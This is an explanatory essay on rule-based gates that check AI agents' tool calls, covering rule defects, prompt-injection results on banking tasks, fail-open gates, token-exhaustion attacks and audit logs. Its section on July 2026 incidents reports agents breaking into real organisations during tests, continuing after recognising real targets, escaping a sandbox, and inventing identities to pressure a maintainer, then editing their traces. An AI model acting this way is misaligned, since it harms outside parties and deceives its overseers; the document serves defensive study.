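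- Two rules conflict and the wrong one has priority. The shop refuses refunds to accounts on a fraud list. A manager adds a higher-priority rule that approves refunds for anyone who has been a customer for five years, so a long-standing customer on the fraud list can now get one.
- A rule blocks its own precondition. The new rule forbids every tool until the agent has identified the customer, and one of those tools is the one that identifies customers.
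- An exception swallows the rule. Someone exempts "verified customers" from the $500 refund limit, but the shop verifies all customers when they sign up. The limit no longer applies to anyone.
- A condition can never be true. A new rule refuses refunds on orders marked "canceled", but the shop's records spell the word "cancelled". The rule never refuses anything.

The blocked precondition is the easiest to notice, because the agent stops working and customers complain. A prohibition that never applies is harder to notice because it draws no complaints. An impossible condition in a permit is safer, since the action stays blocked.

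An edit can also introduce a rule that fails with an error. AWS writes the policies for its agent gateway in a language called Cedar. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine ignores any policy that causes an error, so a "forbid" rule that fails this way has no effect. LeanGuard would refuse the call after such an error. Cedar's validator can catch many of these errors before anyone uses the policy.

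### When other rules contradict a restriction

A rule that faithfully copies one sentence of a policy may still be wrong when combined with the other rules. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, tested this on five public access-control policies, each with a description in ordinary language and a set of formal rules. One of the researchers wrote "deny" rules from the descriptions. The researchers then checked each deny rule against every possible request, up to 794,250 for a single policy.

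In one description, only the sales department can send, view or search invoices. A deny rule that transcribes this restriction would block everyone else, including auditors, who can read invoices under another part of the same policy. Of 23 rules that transcribed an explicit restriction, 16 blocked something that the formal rules permit.

Three Claude models did the same task without seeing the formal rules, and 63 of their 109 transcribed restrictions had this fault. In about 97% of the wrongly blocked cases, the permission came from a different rule than the one the author or model was transcribing. The four sets of deny rules would have blocked between 16% and 78% of everything the policies permit if a company had installed them unchecked.

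Testing a sample of requests may miss this. A rule that wrongly blocks 400 of 600,000 possible requests would pass a test of 1,000 random ones about half the time.

Another 12 of the models' 113 rules never applied to any request. One, for example, restricts "registered private receivers", but all 16 private receivers in the data are unregistered. That rule may still be useful if one registers later.

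The audit treats the formal rules as correct. If the company meant that only the sales department may see invoices, the rule that lets auditors see them is the mistake. The check can find the contradiction, but a person has to decide which rule to change.

### Checking rules that a language model wrote

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how often such defects occur when a language model turns a written policy into rules for a gate on tool calls. Their compiler, NOMOS, splits the policy into clauses and prompts the model five times to propose rules for each one. The model must choose its conditions from a fixed list prepared by a person, such as "the user has not confirmed". NOMOS keeps the rules that appear in most of the attempts.

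Ordinary code checks every candidate rule before the gate uses it. The code compares the rule with the list of available tools and their arguments, and with two tables showing which tools can satisfy each condition and which arguments each condition reads. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the user agreed.

Yu and colleagues compiled the airline and retail policies from τ²-bench, the benchmark Sankar and colleagues used for LeanGuard. The table lists the defects the checks found.

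| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands the user's approval just to read data | 5 | 0 |
| The rule reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool could ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and the code can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Candidates repaired or rejected | 29 of 79 (36.7%) | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |

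The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the user at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two that authenticate users. NOMOS repaired the rule by exempting those two tools.

The percentages count repeated drafts of the same rule, so they don't measure the share of distinct rules with defects. After NOMOS merged the duplicates, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained. The researchers also processed a separate set of candidates with all the checks turned off. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could never have worked properly.

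Rules written by a more capable model still needed checking. The researchers also had a leading commercial model write the airline rules, and one rule would have blocked every tool call.

NOMOS checks each rule separately for deadlocks, so it can miss those that arise from two rules together. Suppose one rule forbids looking up an order until the agent has identified the customer, and another forbids identifying the customer until the agent has looked up an order. Each rule passes the check, but together they stop the agent from doing either. Yu and colleagues built a pair of rules with this fault, and the gate loaded them without flagging the problem. Adding one sensible rule can therefore still deadlock the system.

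### Replaying old conversations

A rule can pass all of these checks and still contradict the policy. While developing NOMOS, the researchers compiled a telephone company's instruction to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The resulting rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when the company would want to send them.

NOMOS looks for such mistakes by replaying old conversations in which an agent completed its task without a gate, and counting how many of the agent's calls the new rules would have refused. The rule about overdue bills would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition also correctly stopped the agent from reactivating a phone line while a bill was overdue, and there it would have refused none of 44 calls. Deleting the rule would have removed this useful protection along with the mistake.

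NOMOS flags a rule for a tool if it would refuse at least 90% of that tool's calls in successful conversations. None of the final airline or retail rules reached that level. The highest rate was for airline bookings, where the gate would have refused five of six calls, mostly because the agent had used one confirmation for several changes.

Smaller mistakes can stay below the threshold. The airline policy says basic economy flights can't be modified but lets customers change the cabin. The compiled rule blocked both, and Yu and colleagues traced four wrong refusals to this mistake. A separate set of handwritten rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets couldn't reveal it.

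Replaying old conversations can't find rules that are too weak. A rule that should stop an attack but never applies would refuse nothing in those conversations, so it would look harmless.

### Did the gate reduce violations?

Yu and colleagues measured violations by checking every tool call that changed the records against their hand-written rules, which were separate from the compiled rules in the gate. In the airline tests, the share of these calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) without the gate to 2.6% (3 of 116) with it. In retail, it fell from 30.8% (188 of 611) to 6.9% (40 of 582).

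The airline agent made a third as many changes with the gate, which refused 226 attempts. It still completed 47.6% of its tasks, compared with 39.2% without the gate. Success on retail tasks fell from 52.4% without the gate to 50.2% with it. Chance could explain both differences.

Without the gate, many violations came from treating one "yes" from the customer as approval for several changes. Under a policy that allows this, the violation rate without the gate was 36.8% for airline and 13.6% for retail. The gate still reduced these rates to 2.6% and 5.3%.

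Most of the remaining retail violations came from missing or incomplete rules, which the checks on individual rules can't find. Of the 40, 21 broke two clauses for which NOMOS had produced no rule. Most of another 14 occurred because the rule requiring confirmation didn't cover the tool that changes a customer's address. Someone has to compare the rules with the original policy to notice that one is missing.

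All three researchers work for a company called Corners and tested their own system. They have published the rules and the checker they used to count violations, but not the compiler or the gate.

### Whose words set the payment limit?

Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS against prompt injection in AgentDojo's banking tasks, and ran Progent's published code on the same tasks with the same model. AgentDojo doesn't include a written policy, so they wrote a one-page policy, which NOMOS compiled into three rules. They revised the policy once after seeing how it affected runs without attacks.

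| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent with automatic policies | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Progent's automatic version uses a language model to write a new policy for each user request. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill "like last month". The request doesn't contain an account number, so a policy based on it can't specify which account the agent may pay. If an attacker plants an account number in a document the agent reads, a payment to that account can go through. All 16 successful attacks against Progent were in tasks where the user hadn't named the recipient's account.

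NOMOS takes its rule from the bank customer's standing policy. The agent may pay only someone the user has named or someone already in the transaction history. This rule stays the same however vague the request is, so it blocks the attacker's account.

The rule also blocks legitimate payments to new accounts. One task asks the agent to pay a bill whose account number appears only in the bill. NOMOS blocks the payment because the rule can't distinguish a real supplier's account number from one an attacker planted in the file.

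The comparison doesn't show how Progent would do with good hand-written policies, because its public code didn't include any. Progent's developers report an attack success rate of 0% with hand-written policies. Yu and colleagues also used a fairly small model to write the automatic policies. Progent's developers report a rate of 1.0% when the model they chose writes them.

The 0% for NOMOS also leaves out payments that an attack caused but the attacker didn't receive, because AgentDojo didn't count them as successful attacks. In 8 of 288 test runs, a planted instruction led the agent to make an unrequested payment to someone in the user's transaction history, which the policy allowed. With another model, Llama 3.3, this happened in 11 of 140 runs. The payments in those runs totaled $41,250, including $40,000 during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

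A real attacker might also get into the transaction history by sending the user a small payment first. The AgentDojo attacks could change the text of existing records but not create new ones, so the test doesn't cover this. The company could prevent this by counting only people the user has paid, but it would have to edit the policy again.

### One policy, different rules

Recompiling an unchanged policy can change what the gate blocks. Yu and colleagues compiled their policy for AgentDojo's travel tasks twice using the same model. One version required the user to have named the calendar event the agent was about to create. The other only required the user to have asked for some change, and it let a planted instruction add a hotel booking to the user's calendar. The stricter version refused the same call on replay. A company that updates one paragraph of its policy and recompiles the whole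 document could therefore weaken a rule from a different paragraph.

Correcting a rule can also have large effects. In AgentDojo's office-chat tasks, one compiled rule was meant to block messages to recipients the user hadn't named. It checked for an argument called "recipient", but several tools used other names for that argument, so the rule never applied to them. With this defect, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. After NOMOS replaced the condition with one that checked the right arguments, none did.

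The correction also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 57.1% to 14.3%, compared with 90.5% without any gate. The tasks often required the agent to message people or open links it had found while reading, and the corrected rule blocked these actions along with the attacks. A company that saw only the drop in completed tasks might undo the correction and leave the agent vulnerable to the attacks again.

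### Removing rules to save money

Payment companies also delete rules, because old ones can be slow to run and can send too many payments to analysts. Aparício and colleagues built ARMS in 2020 to search for rules that a company could switch off. They reported that one merchant could maintain the system's performance with half its rules, where maintaining performance meant catching at least 95% as much fraud as before.

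For that merchant, ARMS gave each possible set of rules a cost:

cost = ½ × (share of rules kept) + ½ × (share of payments sent to analysts)

This formula applies only if the system still meets the 95% requirement. If the original system caught 1,000 frauds, the new one can miss any 50 of them and still meet the requirement, even if all 50 are of one kind that only one rule was catching.

At the second merchant, ARMS put a price on missed fraud:

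cost = 0.05 × (share of rules kept) − 0.95 × (share of fraud caught)

With 90 rules, removing one lowers the first term by 0.05/90, or about 0.00056. This reduction outweighs the missed fraud if the fraud that only that rule catches is less than about 0.06% of all fraud, or roughly one case in 1,700. Both formulas count payments rather than money, so a $50,000 fraud counts the same as a $5 fraud.

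This is a poor way to judge a rule that exists for rare but serious events. ARMS trained on one month of payments at a time. A rule that applies once a year would probably not apply that month, so removing it would appear to save money with no downside. The rule might even apply rarely because it deters fraudsters who know about it. Aparício and colleagues tested ARMS only on past payments, so their results can't show how fraudsters would respond if rules were removed.

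ARMS lets companies mark rules as mandatory, and it never removes these. A sanctions rule or a limit on losses should be mandatory, because its value doesn't depend on how often it fired last month. At the first merchant, ARMS also left all "decline" rules alone, because the company often can't tell whether declining a payment was right. A declined payment never goes through, so no customer reports it as fraud.

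Removing one rule can also disable another. If a company removes a rule that adds cards to the blacklist, the rule that checks the blacklist stays in place but matches fewer cards. ARMS accounts for these connections when it estimates the effect of a deletion, while someone reviewing each rule separately might miss them.

### Comparing two versions with a solver

Replaying last month's payments shows how a rule change would have affected those payments. A *solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, can compare the old and new rules on every possible request.

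Amazon provides tools that do this for policies written in Cedar. They translate each version into a formula that is true for exactly the requests it allows. The solver then looks for a request x for which

new(x) ∧ ¬old(x)

is true, meaning that the new version allows x and the old one refuses it. If no such request exists, the edit hasn't given anyone new permissions. A second search, with the versions swapped, looks for requests that only the old version allows. Together, the two searches show whether the new version is equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive, or more permissive for some requests and less for others.

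AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing application whose original policy lets people view their own photos and any public photo. A developer splits the policy into three shorter rules: owners can view their photos, anyone can view any photo, and nobody can view private photos. The tool reports that the new version, which looks the same, is less permissive because the last rule stops owners from viewing their own private photos. After the developer moves the privacy condition into the second rule, the tool reports that the policy is equivalent to the original.

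*Cedar* (2024), a paper on the language's design, describes a similar mistake in a to-do-list application, where a rule meant to stop interns from creating lists also stopped them from seeing the lists they owned. The paper explains that Cedar's designers restricted the language so that a solver can always determine whether a rule has such an effect. No solver could always do this for a language that allowed arbitrary programs as conditions, because of the halting problem.

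The tools can also examine a single set of rules and report any permit that can never apply, any permit that a "forbid" rule always overrides, and whether the rules refuse every request of some kind. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) ran similar checks on eight example applications and found possible mistakes in three. A typical comparison took the solver less than 40 milliseconds, so a company could run these checks after every edit.

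A company can use the same method to maintain one guarantee through many edits. Suppose it never wants to pay a refund of $500 or more. It can write a reference policy that permits everything except such refunds. After each edit, it can use the solver to check that the reference policy allows everything the new rules allow. If so, the new rules still forbid those refunds.

The solver can do the same for a promise that shouldn't depend on a learned score. If the score is one of the values in the request, the solver checks every value the score could take. An edit that lets a low score override the refund limit would fail the check, even if no past payment had received such a score.

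### What the comparison proves

Torlak, who works at AWS, has proved in Lean that the translation into formulas is correct. If the solver finds no difference between two versions, no valid request can receive different decisions from them. If it does find a difference, it can produce a real request that shows it. The proof assumes that the solver is correct and that the company's data matches the description the company gave the tool.

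AWS states that the results "exactly match how your policies will behave in production". The proof covers the version of the analysis written in Lean, but the AWS service runs a version written in Rust. AWS tests the two against each other every day on random inputs, which is good evidence, but not proof, that they agree.

A new policy that is equivalent to the old one also keeps its mistakes. If the old policy let the wrong people issue refunds, the new one does too. To find that mistake, the company has to compare the rules with a statement of what it wants, such as the reference policy for refunds, and someone has to write that statement correctly.

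The comparison covers every valid set of records, so a later change to the records can't make two equivalent versions behave differently. But it can change what both versions allow. In Torlak's example of an online school, only paying subscribers can take courses in the "premium" category. If an employee moves a course out of that category, people without a subscription may be able to take it, even though nobody has edited a rule. So if a company reviews every edit to its policy but lets anyone edit the categories, people can change what the policy permits without review.

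## What if an action never reaches the gate, or the gate fails?

A solver can prove that an edited policy still forbids every refund of $500 or more, but the proof covers only requests that reach the gate. If the shop also has an old staff page that bypasses the gate, an agent that can open that page can refund any amount without contradicting the proof.

### Three requirements from 1972

The US Air Force met this problem when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumes an attacker who has a legitimate account and can run programs on the machine, so keeping outsiders away isn't enough. Anderson proposes a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. It has to meet three requirements:

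- Nobody can tamper with the check.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If the system suspends the check for some programs, Anderson counts those programs as part of the security mechanism, so they must meet the other two requirements. Suppose a shop lets a nightly program retry failed refunds without going through the gate. That program then becomes part of the gate, and someone has to verify it as carefully as the rest of the gate.

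A Honeywell computer of the time failed on all three counts. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for tasks such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off. The operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

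Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), call the requirement that a system check every access *complete mediation*. Levchenko's university lecture *Principles* (2017) reproduces their page of design principles. The check has to work during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal operation. Saltzer and Schroeder are also wary of systems that save time by reusing an earlier answer. A gate that stores "this agent may pay refunds" for ten minutes can keep approving refunds for ten minutes after a manager withdraws the permission.

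Saltzer and Schroeder want the mechanism to be small so that someone can check its code line by line. This check is necessary because ordinary users don't try improper paths, so a flaw that opens one doesn't show up in ordinary use. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, reports that least privilege has since become standard practice, while simplicity and complete mediation "have failed to thrive".

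### What a proof about the gate leaves open

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, prove that nothing an agent's model writes can make a denied action run, provided that the gate is correct and complete mediation holds. If M is the set of actions that pass through the gate, the guarantee is:

if a is in M and a runs, then the policy allows a

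The company wants this for every action that has an effect, whether or not it is in M. It therefore needs separate evidence that M contains every such action, which analyzing the rules cannot provide. The theorem nearly restates its assumptions, but an engineer can use it to see what else to check. Bhattarai and Vu limit their claim to "mediated tools" and warn that if a system checks some channels less strictly than others, attackers will use the weakest. The attacks that got past LeanGuard showed that an agent's replies are one such channel.

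A company can get much closer to complete mediation by giving the payment service's password only to the gate. The old staff page would then stop working for the agent, even if nobody remembered it existed.

### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, two organisations found that agents had acted against real targets during cybersecurity tests. No outside attacker was involved. The agents were trying to complete difficult tasks and found routes the testers hadn't intended.

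Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total. The task was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left it connected.

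The boundary was missing. Both companies believed it existed, but the only trace of it was a sentence in the prompt. The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

The tests also had no rule for this case, since the prompt didn't limit where the model could look. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the model off the internet. That may be right, but an instruction still relies on the model's judgement, which proved unreliable. In all four runs of one scenario, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. In another incident, Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. Only an internal research model stopped when it realised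 that its target was real, and it had already broken in by then.

Anthropic began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI had a boundary, but it did not meet Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the check.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. These figures don't give a reliable rate for either model because the runs weren't independent. One agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI has found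 no resulting harm.

In this test, the boundary existed but allowed more than the task required. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, but they could also use it to contact strangers. AISI also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because it hadn't been clear with earlier models that this instruction was needed. No agent tried to break out of the isolated environment that protected AISI's own systems, so checking only that barrier would have revealed no problem.

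The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but an alert raised after an action can't prevent it. AISI is now adding live monitoring that can block actions, and finer controls on network access. The network controls may need to distinguish between kinds of request as well as destinations. For example, if a site both supplies tools and accepts messages, the rule has to allow downloads but block posts.

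Both organisations had deliberately switched off the models' usual filters. Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked what its models did, but it gives no test results. Those safeguards include learned classifiers, so the claim is about how likely they are to catch such behaviour.

### A gate that times out

Even if every action reaches the gate, the gate may be unable to decide. Suppose a shop's gate sends a query about each account to a fraud-list service before paying a refund, and waits two seconds for the answer. The service can answer 500 queries a minute and normally receives 100. An attacker sends another 4,900 refund requests a minute. If the service selects queries at random, only one in ten now gets an answer in time.

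A *fail-open* gate pays the refund when no answer arrives, while a fail-closed gate refuses it. The table shows what happens during the flood.

| Who asks for the refund | Fail-open gate | Fail-closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Account on the fraud list | Pays nine in ten | Pays none |
| Honest customer | Pays all | Refuses nine in ten |

With the fail-open gate, the promise "we never refund an account on the fraud list" holds only while the service can handle its traffic, even though nobody has changed the rule. As with learned scores, the promise has to hold for every value the attacker can choose, including "no answer".

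The promise still holds with the fail-closed gate, but the attacker can stop most refunds. Saltzer and Schroeder remarked long ago that sophisticated users of most systems knew at least one way to crash them and lock everyone else out. With an agent, the attacker may not need a flood of requests. If planted text makes the agent propose a forbidden call whenever it reads a certain document, the gate will correctly refuse every time and the user's task may never get done. The published results for CaMeL, Progent and similar gates include the share of tasks completed under attack, but the attackers in those tests were trying to get an action through, and an attacker who wanted refusals might stop more tasks.

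The shop can limit how many checks each account may request, so that a flood from one account blocks only that account. An attacker with thousands of accounts can get around this. The shop could also pay refunds under $20 without a check during an outage, until they add up to $1,000. The promise then becomes a limit on losses, which should cover a whole month because an attacker who can cause one outage can cause another.

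The wording of a rule can determine whether it fails by approving or by refusing. Levchenko reproduces the principle that access should be based on permission instead of exclusion. As with the shop's faulty edits, people notice a wrongful refusal sooner than a wrongful approval. "Refuse if the account is on the fraud list" is an exclusion. If the shop instead writes "pay if the service confirms that the account is in good standing", a missing answer leads to a refusal without any extra code.

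### Limiting what an attacker can waste

Attackers can also exhaust the agent itself by planting material that makes it use far more tokens than its task needs, at the company's expense (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *Bounded Autonomy*). The paper cites a study in which such attacks raised the cost of a query up to 658-fold.

Their system divides each task into fixed subtasks and sends every model call and tool call through a gateway. Each subtask receives a token budget once, and restarting or renaming the subtask doesn't renew it. Before a model call, the gateway reserves the largest number of tokens the call could use. If the budget can't cover that number, the call doesn't run. After the call, the gateway returns whatever was left over. For a task with a total allowance of H tokens, the accounts always satisfy

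H = spent + reserved + not yet used

None of these amounts can be negative, so spending never exceeds H. The proof assumes that no call uses more than its reservation and that the agent can't bypass the gateway, which holds the passwords for the tools.

A hard limit also lets an attacker stop the task by exhausting the budget. Chen and colleagues therefore set aside 10% of H as a recovery pool, which lets an interrupted task resume up to three times. The pool never refills, because an attacker could otherwise provoke interruptions to make the agent use more than its budget. If the outcome of an action is unknown, the system checks the company's records before repeating it, so a payment that went through just before the interruption isn't sent twice.

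They tested the system on 127 tasks from τ²-bench. When there was no attack, the Qwen model completed 76% of the tasks whether or not the defence was on, and used about 180,000 tokens per task. The table shows the results for the strongest version of each attack, compared with an agent that had the same subtasks but no budgets.

| Attack | Tokens per task without defence | Tokens per task with defence | Effect of defence on tasks completed |
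|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded text that stays in the agent's context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 points lower |
| One oversized tool output | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Repeated false error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points higher |

The defence prevented most of the waste from oversized outputs but very little of the waste from false errors. A three-point difference is only about four tasks, but the 14-point loss is harder to dismiss. The other model tested, from DeepSeek, also completed fewer tasks with the defence under the strongest version of that attack.

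The recovery pool mattered more to the agent's usefulness. Averaged over all attack strengths, the defended agent completed 55% to 64% of its tasks with the pool, depending on the attack, and 21% to 31% without it. A plain cut-off therefore kept the agent within budget but let the attacker stop most of its work.

The attacks used only 19% to 39% of the pool, and none of them adapted to the defence. An attacker who could keep causing interruptions would use up the three attempts and end the task. The design therefore limits what the company spends but can't guarantee that the task gets done. The tests also don't show how the gateway would handle a flood of requests like the one in the refund example, because the attacks targeted the agent's token use.

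### "A person will decide"

When a gate can't decide, it can ask a person. This helps when the deciding fact isn't in any record, since a manager can telephone the customer. But the company can then no longer promise that a forbidden action will be refused whatever anyone says, because the outcome depends on the person's answer. Saltzer and Schroeder define a *prescript* as a rule that brings human judgement into a decision so that abuse of access is "discouraged", which is weaker than preventing it.

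An attacker may be able to influence the answer, so it belongs in s with the learned score. The agent in AISI's most serious case tried this by creating false identities to press a project's maintainer to approve its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer still refused. AISI doesn't treat the refusal as proof that human review works, and notes that in several cases the outcome rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

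By contrast, Anthropic's paid testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands, although they had no project of their own to protect. They also tired during sessions, which an attacker could exploit by sending many harmless requests before a dangerous one. The study didn't include such an attacker, so even its late-session results may not be the worst case.

A flood of requests also overwhelms human reviewers before any other part of the system. Suppose the shop's gate sends every refund that times out to a reviewer, who needs 30 seconds for each. At 4,500 timeouts a minute, the shop would need 2,250 reviewers. Even if it could filter out the attacker's requests, the 90 a minute from honest customers would require 45 reviewers. Most requests would go unanswered, so the gate also needs a rule for handling those. If it approves them by default, it fails open again.

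If two people must approve an action, deceiving one of them isn't enough. This helps less if both are careless. If two of Anthropic's testers had judged each command separately and made independent mistakes, both would still have approved about 75% of the dangerous commands.

The order of the checks matters more than the number of reviewers. If the gate blocks every refund above $500 and sends the rest to a manager, a tired or deceived manager can approve a bad refund of $400 but not one of $40,000. If managers can override the limit, anyone who can persuade a manager can get a refund above it.

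## What can an auditor check?

Suppose an auditor visits the shop a year later and finds a $400 refund that went to a thief. Good records can show the auditor that the system followed its rules, but even complete records can't show by themselves that those were the right rules or that the fraud model was reliable.

Solozobov separates evidence that an organisation followed a process from evidence that lets someone judge whether the process was adequate for the risk. An organisation can comply on paper and still be unable to explain a particular decision.

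### How replay works

To *replay* a decision, the auditor takes the facts and the score from the record, runs them through the rules that applied at the time, and checks that

D(x, s) = recorded outcome

The auditor doesn't have to run the learned model, because the record already contains the model's score. A program can therefore check every decision instead of a sample. Sankar and colleagues replayed 7,720 of LeanGuard's decisions.

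A match is weaker evidence if the auditor uses the shop's own engine, because a bug in the engine will produce the same wrong answer twice. If the engine wrongly treats "at least $500" as "more than $500", it will accept a $500 refund both originally and on replay. A second engine, written separately from the same rules, could expose the mistake.

Replay can't show whether the rules were right, because it uses those rules as the standard. For example, refunds allowed by the mistaken exemption for verified customers would all pass replay. Replay also takes the model's score as given, so it can't show whether the model was reliable.

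The auditor can use the same records to see how much the shop depends on its model. They replay each refused payment with one score from every range between the thresholds, and add up the payments whose refusal depended on the score. The total isn't a forecast of losses, since an attacker would send different payments.

### What the record must contain

The table lists what the auditor needs for each decision.

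| Item | What the auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs | What the customer or agent requested |
| Facts the rules read, and their source | Whether "known customer" came from the shop's register or from the agent's own text |
| Score | Which side of the threshold the payment fell on |
| Model version | Which model to test if the score looks wrong |
| Threshold | Whether the score should have led to a review |
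| Rule version | Which rules to replay |
| Rules that fired | Which of several possible rules caused the outcome |
| Outcome, with any human override | Whether the system did what its rules decided |

The record has to contain the facts as they were when the gate made its decision. Suppose the thief's account was added to the fraud list a week after the refund. If the auditor replays the decision with today's list, the replay will reject the refund, and the gate will seem to have broken its rule. The compliance engine that Zhong describes avoids this by saving numbered snapshots of its lists. The record should also distinguish an account that wasn't on the list from a lookup that got no response.

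Thresholds can change within a day. In one of Zhong's examples, a bank's system sent customers who scored above a threshold to a human reviewer. When false alarms rose, the system lowered the threshold from 0.88 to 0.84. A customer with a score of 0.86 would have passed automatically before the change and gone to a reviewer afterwards. An auditor who didn't know the threshold when the customer was scored couldn't tell which outcome was correct.

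Solozobov sorts the evidence an auditor needs into six groups and judges which of them each type of system produces without extra logging software. A plain rule engine produces five, a combination of rules and a learned model produces three, a learned model with a human reviewer produces one, and a system in which several agents delegate work to each other produces none. These are Solozobov's own ratings, not measurements, but they suggest that rules help an auditor regardless of how many attacks they stop, because their thresholds and reasons are already written down.

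The rating of zero doesn't cover simpler agents that work alone with deterministic tools. In the larger systems, according to Solozobov, logs record which functions ran but not why anyone authorised them, and a model may generate a made-up reason afterwards. A gate on tool calls solves part of this problem because each of its decisions is a single event with definite inputs. An auditor can replay that decision even if nobody can reproduce the agent's reasoning.

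### A payment that scored 0.72

An investigator can replay Solozobov's fraudulent payment, which scored 0.72 against a review threshold of 0.75, if one record contains the whole decision.

There are often two records, one from the model and one from the rule engine. Solozobov warns that the model and the rules may belong to different teams, whose systems log in different formats and keep logs for different periods. Suppose the model's log contains the score and the model version, while the rule engine's log contains the threshold, the rules that fired and the outcome. The table shows what the investigator can work out.

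| Logs available | What the investigator can reconstruct | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model's log only | The model gave the payment a score of 0.72 | Which threshold applied, and whether the payment went through |
| Rule engine's log only | The review rule didn't fire, and the payment passed | Whether the score was 0.72 or 0.10, or whether the engine received one at all |
| Both, without a shared payment number | A probable match, based on time and amount | Which score belongs to which payment, if several are similar |
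| Both, with a shared payment number | The path from score to outcome, if the engine used the logged score | Whether the score and the threshold were appropriate |

Without the payment number, an investigator can match a score to the wrong decision. Suppose the thief tried the same purchase twice within a few seconds. The model scored the attempts at 0.72 and 0.78, and the engine accepted the first and sent the second for review. If the two systems' clocks differ slightly, the investigator might match the accepted payment with the 0.78 and conclude that the engine failed to apply its threshold. To prevent this, the rule engine can record the score it received under the same payment number as the model's log.

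The investigator needs the outcomes of many similar payments to judge whether 0.75 was a sensible threshold. If 12 of 200 accepted payments with scores between 0.70 and 0.75 turned out to be fraudulent, the company could compare the losses with the cost of reviewing all 200. Fraud reports can take weeks to arrive, so the outcomes of recent payments may not be known yet.

The score may also be wrong. Solozobov describes a payment that would have scored 0.85 with current data but scored 0.62 because some data was out of date. The log correctly shows 0.62, and the replay correctly accepts the payment. To find the error, the investigator has to compare the recorded facts with the systems they came from. Someone also has to suspect the payment first, and an accepted payment creates no alert or case file.

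A thief who changed the details of a payment to lower its score from 0.90 to 0.72 would leave the same kind of record as an honest customer who scored 0.72, so even a perfect log wouldn't show that the model had been fooled. Monitoring may not help either, because an attacker who understands it can keep the distribution of scores looking normal while fraud increases. Solozobov explicitly doesn't claim that the framework can withstand such attacks. The company has to attack the model to learn how easily someone can fool it, as Zeng and colleagues did with their loan and payment models.

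### Who can change the log?

An auditor can't rely on replay if the person under investigation can edit the records. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (Wang, 2026) begins with a scenario based on industry fraud reports. A company's model flags fraudulent payments, but the finance director has administrative access to the logs and deletes the alerts. The company loses $2.3 million over 18 months, and investigators find nothing in the logs.

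A *tamper-evident* log makes such changes detectable. The usual method relies on a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from some data and that almost certainly changes if the data does. The fingerprint of each entry also covers the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If the director edits an old entry, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. A director who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so someone outside the company has to keep a copy of a recent fingerprint.

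This method can't reveal missing log entries, but an auditor can look for them by comparing the log with the bank statement. A refund on the statement with no matching decision in the log may have bypassed the gate.

Wang's system keeps its records on a *blockchain*, a ledger stored on several computers, which must agree before anything is added. The fraud model runs on an ordinary server, which sends the ledger the model's score and the five inputs that contributed most to it. A program on the ledger records these before anyone can approve the payment. It then records each approval and releases the money only once it has all of them. An insider therefore can't approve a payment without it being logged.

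Wang simulated a finance manager who submits five payments, worth $50,000 in total, to a supplier the manager controls. The model gives each payment a fraud probability above 0.85, but the manager approves all five. In an ordinary system, the manager could delete the warnings, leaving auditors with only the approvals. With the ledger, auditors can see the warnings and the model's reasons for them. They can also see that the same manager approved all five payments within ten minutes.

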